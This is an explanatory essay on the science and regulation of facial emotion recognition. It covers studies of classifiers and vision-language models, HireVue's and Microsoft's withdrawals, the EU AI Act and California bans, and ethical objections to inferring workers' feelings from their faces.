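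Sometimes the face shows too little for software or people to use. In Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, 40 people talked to a robot that explained recipes and made deliberate errors, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported mistakes in 27% of exchanges.

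The researchers then trained software to detect these mistakes from the person's face. They measured how often it scored an exchange with a mistake higher than one without, where random guessing would get 50%. The best version reached 48%. The same kind of network reached 78% when trained on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral, so the method could work when expressions were clear.

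Seventeen people watched 20 of the robot exchanges without sound and judged whether each contained a mistake. They were right 56% of the time on average. Only six of the exchanges contained a reported mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, as high as the best of the 17. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed, because people who could report a mistake by pressing it had less reason to frown. Noticing a mistake is also not an emotion, although it may cause one.

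### Smiles labelled as anger or sadness

Software can also misread plainly visible expressions, and it may do so more for some groups than for others. Khan and Stinson tested two programs, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, using FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs fairly balanced by perceived race. In a sample of 2,650 results, many of the people the programs had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or had neutral faces.

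| Race as observers perceived it | Smiling, among faces labelled negative | Neutral, among faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The differences from white faces were statistically significant except for smiling Latino and smiling Middle Eastern faces.

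These are errors regardless of what the person felt. A coder can see a smile, and few observers would call a smiling face angry, so software that labels it angry has failed even to predict the emotion people perceive.

Khan and Stinson conclude that the programs were more likely to give a negative label to smiling people whom observers did not see as white. Their figures do not quite establish this, because they show the share of negatively labeled faces that were smiling, when the conclusion depends on the share of smiling faces that were labeled negatively. If one group smiles in more of its photographs, a larger share of its negative labels will fall on smiling faces, even if the software makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone. To rule this out, the audit would have to report how often each group smiled and how often it received negative labels.

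The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Annotators may have judged some groups more harshly, and Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged faces more negatively when they saw the person as belonging to another race. But only 4% of the pictures they sampled from the two training collections showed people with the darkest skin, too few to test the labels for bias. This shortage could also have caused errors, because the software had few such faces to learn from.

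In the driving study, the software could not read some passengers' expressions, which van Elburg and colleagues attributed partly to skin tone, along with glasses and looking down. Their results therefore describe only the people whose faces the software could read.

### Students' own reports

The most favourable comparison with self-report comes from education. In *A Multi-Componential Analysis of Emotions during Complex Learning*, Harley, Bouchet and colleagues (2015) studied 67 undergraduates learning about a complex science topic with MetaTutor, a computer tutor. The students rated 19 emotional states five times during the session. These ratings showed 75.6% agreement with the output of FaceReader, a commercial program that analysed the students' faces through a webcam.

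High agreement is easier to reach when most people feel much the same. In *Aligning and Comparing Data on Emotions Experienced during Learning with MetaTutor*, an earlier paper on 67 college students, Harley, Bouchet and Azevedo found that most states were neutral or positive. Suppose that 80% of students' reports and 80% of the software's outputs were neutral or positive, and the rest negative. Even if the outputs were unrelated to the reports, the two would fall in the same category 68% of the time (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). A school would mainly want to find the few students who are frustrated or lost, and overall agreement is a poor measure of how well the software would do that.

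Harley and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which agreed poorly with both the students' reports and the software. In the driving study, skin conductance had tracked discomfort better than facial expression did. It responds to many kinds of arousal, so it may be more useful during a harsh stop than a biology lesson.

Researchers can also train software on self-reports instead of observers' labels. Georgiou and colleagues include one such test, Hume-Reaction, in which the people on video rated the strength of their own reactions in seven categories. The best program's predictions correlated with these ratings at .53 on average, and two others reached .31 and .33. The best result is well above the .30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between reported emotions and predicted expressions, possibly because the software could use any movement that improved its predictions. Still, the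 best program's predictions account for only 28% of the variation in what people reported.

### Predicting an outcome without naming a feeling

Küster and colleagues accept that the link between faces and feelings is weak, but think the software can still be useful. If a company wants to know which of several products a customer will choose, it may not matter whether a frown comes from dislike or concentration, so long as the software predicts the choice correctly. They suggest feeding the software's measurements into a second program that learns which ones predict the outcome in that setting.

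This is a sound defence, because anyone can check the prediction against what the customer buys. Küster and colleagues describe a study of advertisements in which people who smiled a moderate amount were more likely to intend to buy than people who smiled very little or a great deal. A company misled by the usual labels into assuming that more "happiness" meant more sales would have picked the wrong advertisement. The study measured intentions, however, and Küster and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well facial measurements predict real purchases.

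The meaning of a movement can also depend on the person. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* (Azevedo, Bouchet and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of how accurately students judged their own learning. Students who lowered their brows more (action unit 4) judged more accurately if they knew little about the topic beforehand, but less accurately if they already knew a good deal. A tutoring program could use this pattern without classifying a lowered brow as anger, confusion or effort, but it would need a measure of the student's prior knowledge.

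A 2026 study of 27 married couples measured facial synchrony, the degree to which two people's faces move together. Measuring synchrony does not require labeling emotions, but synchrony describes the pair and cannot show what either spouse feels. With 27 couples, a correlation has to reach about .38 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can miss a moderate relationship, and a result just above that threshold is likely to be an overestimate. Married people also know each other's faces unusually well, so a pattern found among them may not hold for an interviewer and an applicant who have just met.

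## Actors' faces with and without the scene

When people judge a face, they can usually also see the body and the surroundings, and they often know what has just happened. Much of the software's difficulty might come from analyzing only the face. If so, a program that also analyzed the scene could infer feelings much better. Psychologists have tested how much the scene helps human observers, and engineers now build models that can use it too.

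### Six hundred posed scenes

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* is the study behind Barrett's specificity figure for scowling. It drew its material from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave actors detailed scenes to play and photographed them as they developed the part. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. In another, a woman confronts the lover who rejected her, and his wife, as they leave a restaurant. Earlier researchers had mostly given untrained people a single line, such as that a cousin has died and they feel very sad, which strongly encourages a stereotypical pout.

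Le Mau and colleagues used 604 photographs of 155 actors. 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions, including anger, fear, awe, pride and shame. The researchers assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest typical rating, which gave 128 scenarios for anger, 94 for fear and only two for awe. Three FACS coders then recorded the action units in every face by eye, because software had systematically miscoded some of the units.

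To compare a pose with the predicted configuration, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (action units found in both) / (action units in the pose + action units in the prediction)

Suppose the predicted scowl consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor lowers the brows, tightens the lids and parts the lips (4, 7 and 25). The prediction and the actor's face share two units, so m = 4/7, or 0.57. The median score was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for both fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though the score for awe is based on two photographs. The medians for all other emotions were below 0.4, which Le Mau and colleagues call weak. They borrowed that threshold from Haidt and Keltner, but it fits poorly here because the score measures how much of a configuration appeared in a face, not how many faces showed it.

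The researchers also grouped the scenarios by how similar their emotion ratings were, without using the 13 categories, to see whether similar scenes produced similar faces. In 34 of the 80 groups, the median match between poses was at least 0.4. Only one of those 34 resembled a predicted configuration, the one for fear, and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. In one group, the actors smiled with raised cheeks and tightened lids in scenes of happiness, interest, pride and surprise. But most of the very consistent groups contained only two to four poses, so some of their consistency may be due to chance.

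Strong emotion didn't make the poses more typical. In the 444 scenes that readers rated as most intense, the average match was 0.30, compared with 0.32 across all scenes. This weakens the argument that laboratory studies miss the predicted faces because the emotions in them are too mild. However, actors may hold back in such scenes where other people would not.

### What half of the scowls meant

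Le Mau and colleagues calculated the 48% "false positive rate" for scowling by dividing the scowls in scenes of other emotions by all the scowls, so about half of the scowling actors were playing something other than anger. The airport calculation needs a different rate, the percentage of non-angry people who scowl. The earlier result, that a scowl lowered the probability of anger, used 48% for this rate and is therefore wrong.

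The right rate can be roughly estimated. Le Mau and colleagues write that the actors scowled in about 30% of anger scenes, or about 38 of 128. If those were 52% of all scowls, the actors also scowled in about 35 of the other 476 scenes, a rate of about 7%. If 5% of passengers were angry, a scowl would then raise the probability of anger from 5% to about 18%.

The scowl was informative in the photographs, too. Anger scenes made up 21% of the collection, but someone who guessed "anger" for every scowling actor would have been right about half the time, which is well above chance but still far too unreliable for judging one person.

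### Face, scenario or both

Another 842 people rated the faces without the scenarios, and 845 rated each face together with its scenario. Le Mau and colleagues found that the scenario-alone ratings predicted the combined ratings better than the face-alone ratings did, with median correlations of .84 and .66. The face-alone and scenario-alone ratings correlated at only .37, so people who saw just the face often missed what the scene was about.

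The face still contributed to the combined judgments. If we treat the three median correlations as coming from a single set of ratings, face and scenario together explain about 85% of the variation in those judgments. Of that, 41 percentage points are unique to the scenario and 14 to the face. The scenario had the larger separate effect for every emotion except anger.

The comparison somewhat favored the scenarios. A scenario can describe who has done what to whom, and readers found nearly four of the 13 emotions in the average scenario, compared with between one and two in the average face. Some scenarios included words such as "angry" or "surprised", although Barrett says in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* that the actors worked from scenarios without emotion words. Schatz may also have picked unusual pictures for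 his books. Nobody asked the actors what they felt, so the study compares faces with what readers thought a scene was about.

Basic emotion theorists can accept that a scenario changes how people read a face. In their view, a scowl has its own meaning, which context adjusts. Barrett argues that facial movements have no meaning of their own, and that observers infer it from the context. The ratings fit both views, because both predict that a scenario will influence people's judgments.

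### Winning and losing a point

Barrett illustrates her argument with a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open. A single picture proves little, since anyone can search for a misleading one. *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) tested the same effect with many players.

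One study used 176 pictures of professional tennis players, half taken just after the player won a point and half just after the player lost one. Viewers saw the face, the body or both, and rated how negative or positive the player's expression was. Those who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers. Those who saw only the face rated both groups as equally negative.

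The viewers did not notice how much they relied on the body. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 53% of viewers who saw the face and body together said they had relied on the face. In a group that only heard the pictures described, 80% expected to use the face alone and nobody expected to use the body alone. When the researchers put winning faces on losing bodies and vice versa, judgments mostly followed the body. Aviezer told WRVO (2012) that in a full picture of a player winning a point, "the face looks like a victorious face". Each group had only 15 people, but the swapped pictures gave the same result as the original ones.

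Two sets of faces may differ even if viewers can't tell them apart. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?*, Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015) had a FACS expert code four facial movements in the same pictures without knowing who had won.

| Movement | Winners, % | Losers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows (action unit 4) | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| Raised cheeks (6) | 52.3 | 39.8 |
| Smile (12) | 27.3 | 10.2 |
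| Mouth stretched open (27) | 53.4 | 31.8 |

Only the differences in smiling and mouth opening were statistically significant. Together, those two movements correctly classified 65.3% of the players as winners or losers, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers then told a new group of viewers, truthfully, that more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners, but this made no difference to their ratings.

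People may do better when the question is simpler. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, viewers had to choose whether each face showed a win or a loss, and they were right about 62% of winning faces and 63% of losing faces. So the faces carry some information, and software trained on the actual result of each point might use it better than people do, much as Hoque's program did with frustrated smiles. But software trained on viewers' labels would classify both winners and losers as unhappy.

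The result of a point is also only a stand-in for the player's feelings. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* asked players what they felt. They mostly reported positive emotions after winning a point and negative ones after losing it, but someone who knew only the score would have been wrong about the few exceptions. Players who felt more strongly also expressed more, which supports the common-sense view that expression reflects feeling to some extent.

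### How much faces still count

In *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) found that faces still matter when people know more, although the examples of the actors and the tennis players could suggest otherwise. They combined experiments in which people judged a face alone, a body or scene alone, and the two together. Their main measure, with 752 results from 30 articles, was how often viewers chose the emotion label that the experimenters had assigned. The table gives each change as an effect size in standard deviations.

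| What the experimenters added | Average change in agreement, % | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| A face, to a body or scene | 30.9 | 3.23 |
| A body or scene, to a face | 14.2 | 1.23 |
| Something that showed the same emotion | +12.6 | 0.70 |
| Something that showed a different emotion | −29.1 | 3.23 |

The first two rows cover changes in either direction. Adding a face changed people's judgments of a body or scene at least as much as adding a body or scene changed their judgments of a face. Conflicting information had a larger effect than matching information, partly because agreement was often already high and had little room to rise.

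Faces seem to have more than twice the influence of context, but the difference was not statistically significant once Steward and colleagues accounted for whether the two sources conflicted and how clear each one was. They measured clarity by how many viewers chose the expected label for a face or body shown alone. Most laboratory faces are exaggerated poses, which makes them clearer than most of the bodies experimenters pair them with. The researchers conclude that faces have no special priority. That goes a little too far, since a difference can be real without reaching significance, and the results varied a great deal between studies. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, so all the effects may be smaller than the table suggests.

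The tennis players' bodies mattered so much partly because their postures were clearer than their faces. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2017), in *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, likewise found that people recognised players' expressions more easily when the body matched. People judging a posed smile on a vaguely tense body would probably rely more on the face. The meta-analysis left out written descriptions, so it doesn't show whether people would rely more on a clear face or on one of Schatz's scenarios.

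Steward and colleagues deliberately write "agreement" where other researchers write "accuracy", because the experiments do not measure what the people in the pictures felt.

### A new model with an old rule

A conventional emotion classifier crops the image to the face before labelling it, so it can't use a tennis player's posture. A vision-language model accepts images and text together and answers in text. A user can therefore give it the whole scene, including the player's posture, and describe what happened beforehand.

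Developers don't always use that ability. In *Facial-R1*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision-language model to examine a face, list its action units, explain what they mean and name an emotion. In one example, the only coded movement is action unit 14, the dimpler, which tightens the corner of the mouth and pulls it inwards. The model describes the corner as raised, which would be closer to action unit 12, calls this "a hallmark of contempt" and gives "contempt" as its answer. Its output doesn't mention that the person might be amused or sceptical, or might just have a crooked smile.

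The model's instructions discourage such doubts by forbidding uncertain or negative expressions, including "maybe" and "not". A table of action units lists happiness as the only possible emotion for raised cheeks and disgust as the only one for a wrinkled nose. Yet about 40% of the tennis players who had just lost a point raised their cheeks. The same table lists no emotion for action unit 14, so the "hallmark" must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the text used to train the original model or the labels on the pictures.

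During training, the model earned separate rewards for naming the action units in the dataset, giving the dataset's emotion label and following the required format. To produce more training examples, the researchers gave it the correct emotion and told it to write an explanation leading to that answer. Such an explanation can sound convincing whatever the answer is. In one example, lowered brows, raised upper lids and tightened lids help to show anger. In another, the same three movements suggest puzzlement, alertness and concentration, and the answer is "neutral". Both answers may be reasonable, since the lips and the rest of the brows differ, but each also matches the dataset's label.

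Facial-R1 matched 92.1% of the labels in RAF-DB, while GPT-4o, a general model without this training, matched 62.7%. The gap shows how well Facial-R1 learned the way annotators label faces, but its explanations make the labels it produces look like knowledge about the person.

Directing a general model's attention to the face does not necessarily help either. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used red circles to highlight facial expressions, overlaid heat maps of facial motion and combined video frames into one picture. All of these made the model's emotion labels worse. Without them, it scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

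### Apologising to someone who is concentrating

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested whether a model given the whole scene does better. The researchers used 36 video clips of people building and painting a wooden bird feeder while a robot handed them objects. Observers described in their own words what emotions each person was expressing. The researchers compared those descriptions with the output of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and of a simpler system that combined a facial emotion label with a list of objects in the picture.

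The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored .860 for similarity to the observers' descriptions, and the simpler system scored .771. Part of Gemini's advantage came from writing sentences, as the observers did. When it had to answer with one emotion and a few objects, its score fell to .810. Its emotion labels alone scored .808 and the face-based program's scored .799, a difference that could be due to chance. Context clearly improved the description of the scene, but whether it improved the reading of the emotion is less clear.

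The researchers also compared how positive the texts sounded, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the face-based system was .43 more negative than the observers, which fits the complaint in the paper's title, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was .58 more positive. Hong and colleagues count Gemini's result as better alignment because the observers' descriptions were mostly neutral or positive, but Gemini differed more from the observers than the face-based system did.

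In a second study, 40 people packed sweets with a robot that sometimes failed on purpose by stopping too far away to hand over the items. After each delivery, participants described what they were feeling. Their descriptions had a similarity of .693 to Gemini's, well below the .860 for observers. These scores measure similarity, not accuracy, and are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the first study, even lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" averaged .771 against the observers' descriptions, and Hong and colleagues don't report how similar two unrelated descriptions would be. The tasks also differed, and people may describe their own feelings in different words from the ones they use for a stranger's. The drop is therefore only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if Gemini's descriptions reflect what an observer can see.

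Gemini's description also shaped the robot's apology after a failure. When the description included joy and amusement, the robot said "What a wonderful laugh!" before mentioning the wait. The person may have been enjoying the mishap or laughing in frustration, just as most of Hoque's participants smiled when frustrated. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apologies to a fixed one, though neither kind restored trust. Gemini's descriptions matched the feelings of those 31 only slightly better than those of the other nine (.697 and .678), a difference that could be chance. People can like a considerate apology even if the robot hasn't understood them.

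### Predicting what the person reports

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) made a more direct comparison by testing models trained on observers' labels against speakers' reports of their own emotions. Agreement was scored with a form of correlation that is also lower when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The score was about 0 for activation (how energised or calm the speakers felt) and about .3 for how pleasant their feelings were. The score for pleasantness rose to between .6 and .8 when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them personally.

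The last result is the best evidence here that observers' labels can indicate what a person feels. That may depend on the person talking about something important to them, which can give them both a reason and the words to make their feelings plain. A job applicant answering a routine question or a passenger waiting in a queue gives a model less evidence of what they feel.

Some researchers leave the face out. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses a model to predict what emotion a picture will evoke in a particular viewer. In some versions, the model also receives the viewer's age, gender and country, and how strongly the viewer reported feeling that emotion beforehand. Correct predictions therefore come from the picture and, in those versions, from what the viewer had already reported.

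The same could be true of a model that sees both the face and the scene. Suppose 70% of customers are annoyed when a robot's delivery fails. A model that always answers "annoyed" after a failure is right 70% of the time without looking at anyone, and observers who know about the failure will probably agree with it. Now suppose 40% of the annoyed customers frown, and 20% of the others do. By Bayes' rule, a frowning customer has an 82% chance of being annoyed, and one who isn't frowning has a 64% chance. "Annoyed" is the best guess in both cases, so adding the face never changes the answer. The model is still wrong about the 30% who aren't annoyed, even though the camera was meant to tell them apart from the rest.

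More context could help with some of those customers. A model might learn that a customer was in no hurry, or whom that customer usually smiles at. But to show that the face contributes anything, researchers would have to repeat Le Mau's comparison of the face alone, the scenario alone and both together, using people's own reports of what they felt as the standard. Hong and colleagues had such reports but did not test Gemini on the scene without the face.

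## Hiring tools, Microsoft's withdrawal and the European Union ban

Companies began selling facial analysis to employers before it had been tested against people's own reports of what they felt. By 2019, the video interview company HireVue was scoring job applicants partly on their faces. Campaigners challenged it, and within a few years Microsoft had withdrawn its emotion labels and the European Union had banned most emotion recognition at work and in education.

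### HireVue and the job interview

HireVue's software assigned traits and qualities to applicants' facial expressions, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company claimed its tools could measure "emotional intelligence", "psychological traits" and "cognitive ability", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021). These are lasting traits rather than passing feelings, so inferring them from a face goes even further beyond the visible evidence than inferring anger from a scowl.

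In November 2019, EPIC complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* accuses the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants' qualifications from their appearance.

In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020 (HireVue, 2021). It said that software had become much better at predicting from applicants' language, and that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". EPIC reports that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern".

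Neither reason concedes that the facial scores were wrong. A score can be related to job performance and still add nothing to a better predictor. The share of variation in performance that the face explains beyond the words is

(r_f − r_w × r_fw)² / (1 − r_fw²)

where r_f is the correlation between the facial score and performance, r_w is the correlation between the language score and performance, and r_fw is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose r_f is .20 and r_fw is .45. If the language score correlates with performance at .20, the face adds 1.5% to the explained variation. If better language software raises that correlation to .40 and the other two stay the same, the face adds only 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but they show how HireVue could drop the face for the reason it gave without deciding that the face had never been informative.

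HireVue announced an audit of its algorithms in the same press release. A firm founded by Cathy O'Neil examined one assessment, for early-career applicants, and concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This conclusion concerns fairness, so it isn't evidence that HireVue could tell from a face who would do the job well.

HireVue kept the video interviews and the automated analysis of what applicants say. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reports that it also continued to use intonation and behaviour. A flat voice can come from boredom, nerves or a bad microphone, so HireVue still had the problem of inferring applicants' qualities from outward signs.

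### What Microsoft withdrew and kept

Microsoft gave up more of its original claim. It had once said that the emotions its software detected were universally communicated with particular facial expressions. In June 2022, it announced that it would retire the feature and gave three reasons specific to emotion: privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the inability to generalise the link between face and feeling "across use cases, regions, and demographics". The third reason largely contradicts its earlier claim of universality.

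Microsoft also worried that customers might misuse the labels, for example to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It closed the feature to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

Microsoft retired its estimates of age, gender, hair, facial hair, makeup and smiling at the same time. A smile is a visible movement that a coder can check, so the scientific objection to emotion labels doesn't apply to it. But a smile score can still be misused, because a customer who wants to know who is happy can easily treat it as a measure of happiness.

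Microsoft still let any customer detect faces, head position, and landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. It also kept the retired features for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft retired emotion labels only in the Azure Face service. Its commitment to analyse other systems carefully was much weaker.

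Withdrawing one product also restricts access to emotion recognition less than it would have in 2019, because a developer can now ask a general vision-language model what someone in a picture is feeling.

### What counts as emotion recognition in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data that software derives from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing.

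Under Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, is not an emotion recognition system. It becomes one when someone uses the expression to identify or infer an emotion. The recital's list of emotions includes happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

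This is close to the distinction between facial movement and felt emotion, but the Act has no separate category for perceived emotion. A vendor could argue that "angry, 80%" only predicts how observers would label the face. That fairly describes what a classifier learns, but it is unlikely to be a good legal defence if the customer buys the software to find out which employees are angry.

The lawmakers explain their scientific doubts in recital 44. They write that expressions vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The fieldwork with the Himba and Trobrianders and the laboratory studies of spontaneous expression also suggest this. The lawmakers name three shortcomings of the software: limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues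 used in 2019.

### The ban and its borderline cases

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system for that purpose as well as using it, and has no exception for consent.

Recital 44 cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as well as the scientific doubts. That imbalance helps explain why the ban is limited to those settings, since a face is no easier to interpret in a supermarket than in an office. A shopper who dislikes the camera can usually go elsewhere, while an employee or a pupil risks much more by objecting.

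The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but their examples show which uses the Commission considers prohibited.

| Use | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition |
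| A supermarket uses cameras to track whether its staff are happy | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Outside this ban |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Banned |
| A school infers pupils' attention or interest with emotion recognition | Banned |
| An online exam tracks where students look, without inferring emotion | Outside this ban |
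| Trainee actors practise with emotion recognition that can't affect their grades | Allowed |
| Software infers an employee's mood from the words of an email | Outside this ban, because text is not biometric data |

The first two rows could involve the same camera and the same smiles, but the employer makes a different claim about the smiles in each. The broadcaster could still discipline a newsreader for smiling too little, and the newsreader might find that just as oppressive, but both sides could check the claim against the recording.

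The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Medical use covers purposes such as therapy with an approved medical device, but not general stress monitoring. An employer can't use emotion recognition to look for burnout among staff, even with good intentions.

A system that predicts job performance directly from facial movements, without inferring an emotion or intention, may fall outside the ban, much like the outcome predictions that Küster and colleagues recommend for consumer research. The Act would still classify it as high-risk because it is software for selecting job applicants. HireVue's old facial analysis could therefore have been either banned or merely regulated, depending on whether it inferred emotions or intentions.

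### Permitted uses after the Digital Omnibus

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is generally legal but high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, document their systems' accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition as a use in its own right, and the later one to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

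The amendment left in place both the ban and a separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with an exception for some criminal investigations. Until December 2027, a shop may have to tell customers that software is inferring their emotions, but no one has to document how accurate the inferences are.

Even that documentation may not show whether the software detects what people feel. The Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy and the measures they used, but it doesn't require them to check emotion labels against what people report feeling. A provider could presumably cite agreement with observers' labels instead.

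Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none for emotion recognition at work or in education appears to have become public. The AI Act's ban does not cover assessing customers' emotions, but doing so can still break EU data protection law. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to assess customers' emotions in recorded telephone calls.

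### Monitoring at work in 2026

Employers are collecting more data about their staff, but much of it doesn't concern emotion. InternetUA cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that about 60% of large companies use software to monitor work, for example by recording keystrokes, screen activity or location. The estimate doesn't cover how many companies analyse faces.

Burger King announced in 2026 that it would give staff headsets with a chatbot called Patty, which tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" (KESQ, *Your boss is watching you*, 2026). Patty only has to detect behaviour, as do the office doors in Beijing that open when someone smiles.

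Other systems try to assess something closer to a mental state. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes webcams that capture employees' facial expressions and body movements to judge whether they are paying attention. InternetUA reports that lorries already carry cameras with Visage Technologies software that checks the driver's face for signs of tiredness or lost concentration.

More tools for monitoring workers' emotions may follow. Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on workers' emotions, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence of what employers will use. But it does suggest that Microsoft did not decide to leave the field altogether when it withdrew in 2022.

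InternetUA also cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 70% of respondents oppose emotion recognition at work. In the same article, the psychologist Tara Behrend warns that constant monitoring can increase anxiety and contribute to burnout. Employees may start managing their expressions to get better results from the algorithm, which would distract them from their work and make their faces less informative about how they feel.

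California now has its own ban, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 along with three other laws on AI and surveillance at work (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state.

This is broader than the EU ban in that the inference doesn't have to come from biometric data. Software that searches employees' emails for signs of unhappiness would probably be illegal in California but not under the EU ban. It is narrower in that it protects employees but doesn't mention job applicants. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and the final version omits an earlier draft's provision for employees to sue their employers.

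California's safety clause is also unclear. The Assembly's analysis describes an earlier draft that let employers use surveillance for safety only if the tool did not infer emotions. The final text permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if they are not used in prohibited ways. An employer could read this as allowing emotion recognition for safety, while an employee could argue that the prohibitions apply to safety tools too.

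### The case against the score

The most direct ethical objection is that people can suffer for feelings they didn't have. In the airport example, where 10% of calm passengers scowled, 84% of the people who scowled were not angry. An employer who held back everyone labeled "angry" might likewise treat most of them unfairly. If the errors affected some racial groups more often than others, this would also be discrimination.

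Better software could weaken this objection, but it would strengthen the objection that emotion recognition invades privacy. A program that always correctly identified what employees felt would leave them no privacy about resentment, grief or attraction, even when they were doing their jobs well. Many people would presumably find this worse than inaccurate software, which suggests that inaccuracy is not their only reason for opposing emotion recognition.

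People also have little evidence with which to contest a score. An employee accused of arriving late can produce a train ticket or a door record, but one accused of being angry can usually only deny it, and the employer may have bought the software to avoid relying on what employees say. Human review doesn't solve this by itself. According to Xinhua, another of California's new laws requires a person to use relevant supporting information to corroborate a disciplinary decision that relies mainly on an automated system. A manager who watches the same video and sees the same scowl confirms that the employee scowled but adds no evidence that the employee was angry.

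The remaining objection is that when a manager trusts the score over the employee, the employee loses the standing people normally have to be believed about their own feelings unless there is good reason for doubt. Self-reports can be wrong, and a close friend may notice that someone is upset before that person does. But unlike a classifier trained on strangers' labels, the friend knows the person, can explain what prompted the thought and can be talked out of it.

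### Uses that people may want

These objections are much weaker when the person wants the information and controls what happens to it. A blind person who uses an app to learn that a companion is smiling gets information that sighted people already have. The app only has to report the smile, or say that the companion looks happy, and the user can judge the rest from the conversation. The companion may not have agreed to the analysis, but isn't much worse off than with a sighted friend, as long as the app keeps no record.

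If a patient can't speak, there is no account of their pain for the software to override, so a nurse could use a facial sign of pain as a reason to check. But a doctor who trusted the software's score over a patient who can speak would be making the same mistake as an employer who trusts it over an applicant's own account.

Whether a signal is useful for safety depends on how bad each kind of error is. If acting when nothing is wrong does harm *a*, and failing to act when something is wrong does harm *b*, acting makes sense when the probability of a problem exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If an unnecessary warning to a lorry driver does 1 unit of harm and missing a sign of sleepiness does 99, a warning is worth giving at any probability above 1%. If rejecting a good job applicant is as bad as hiring a poor one, the threshold for rejection is 50%. A signal that gives a 16% probability of a problem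 would therefore justify warning the driver but not rejecting the applicant.

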